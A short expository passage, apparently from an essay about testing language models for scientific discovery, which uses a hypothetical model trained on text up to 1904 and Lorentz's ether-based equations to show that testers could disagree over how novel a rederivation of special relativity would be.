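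Before running a model, testers would have to agree on how new a particular discovery would be. Suppose a model's training text ended in 1904, the year before Einstein published special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz had already published the theory's central equations, but he interpreted them as effects of motion through an invisible medium, the ether. If the model dropped the ether and derived the equations from Einstein's two principles, one critic could call that a small step from Lorentz and another could call it a new theory of space and time.
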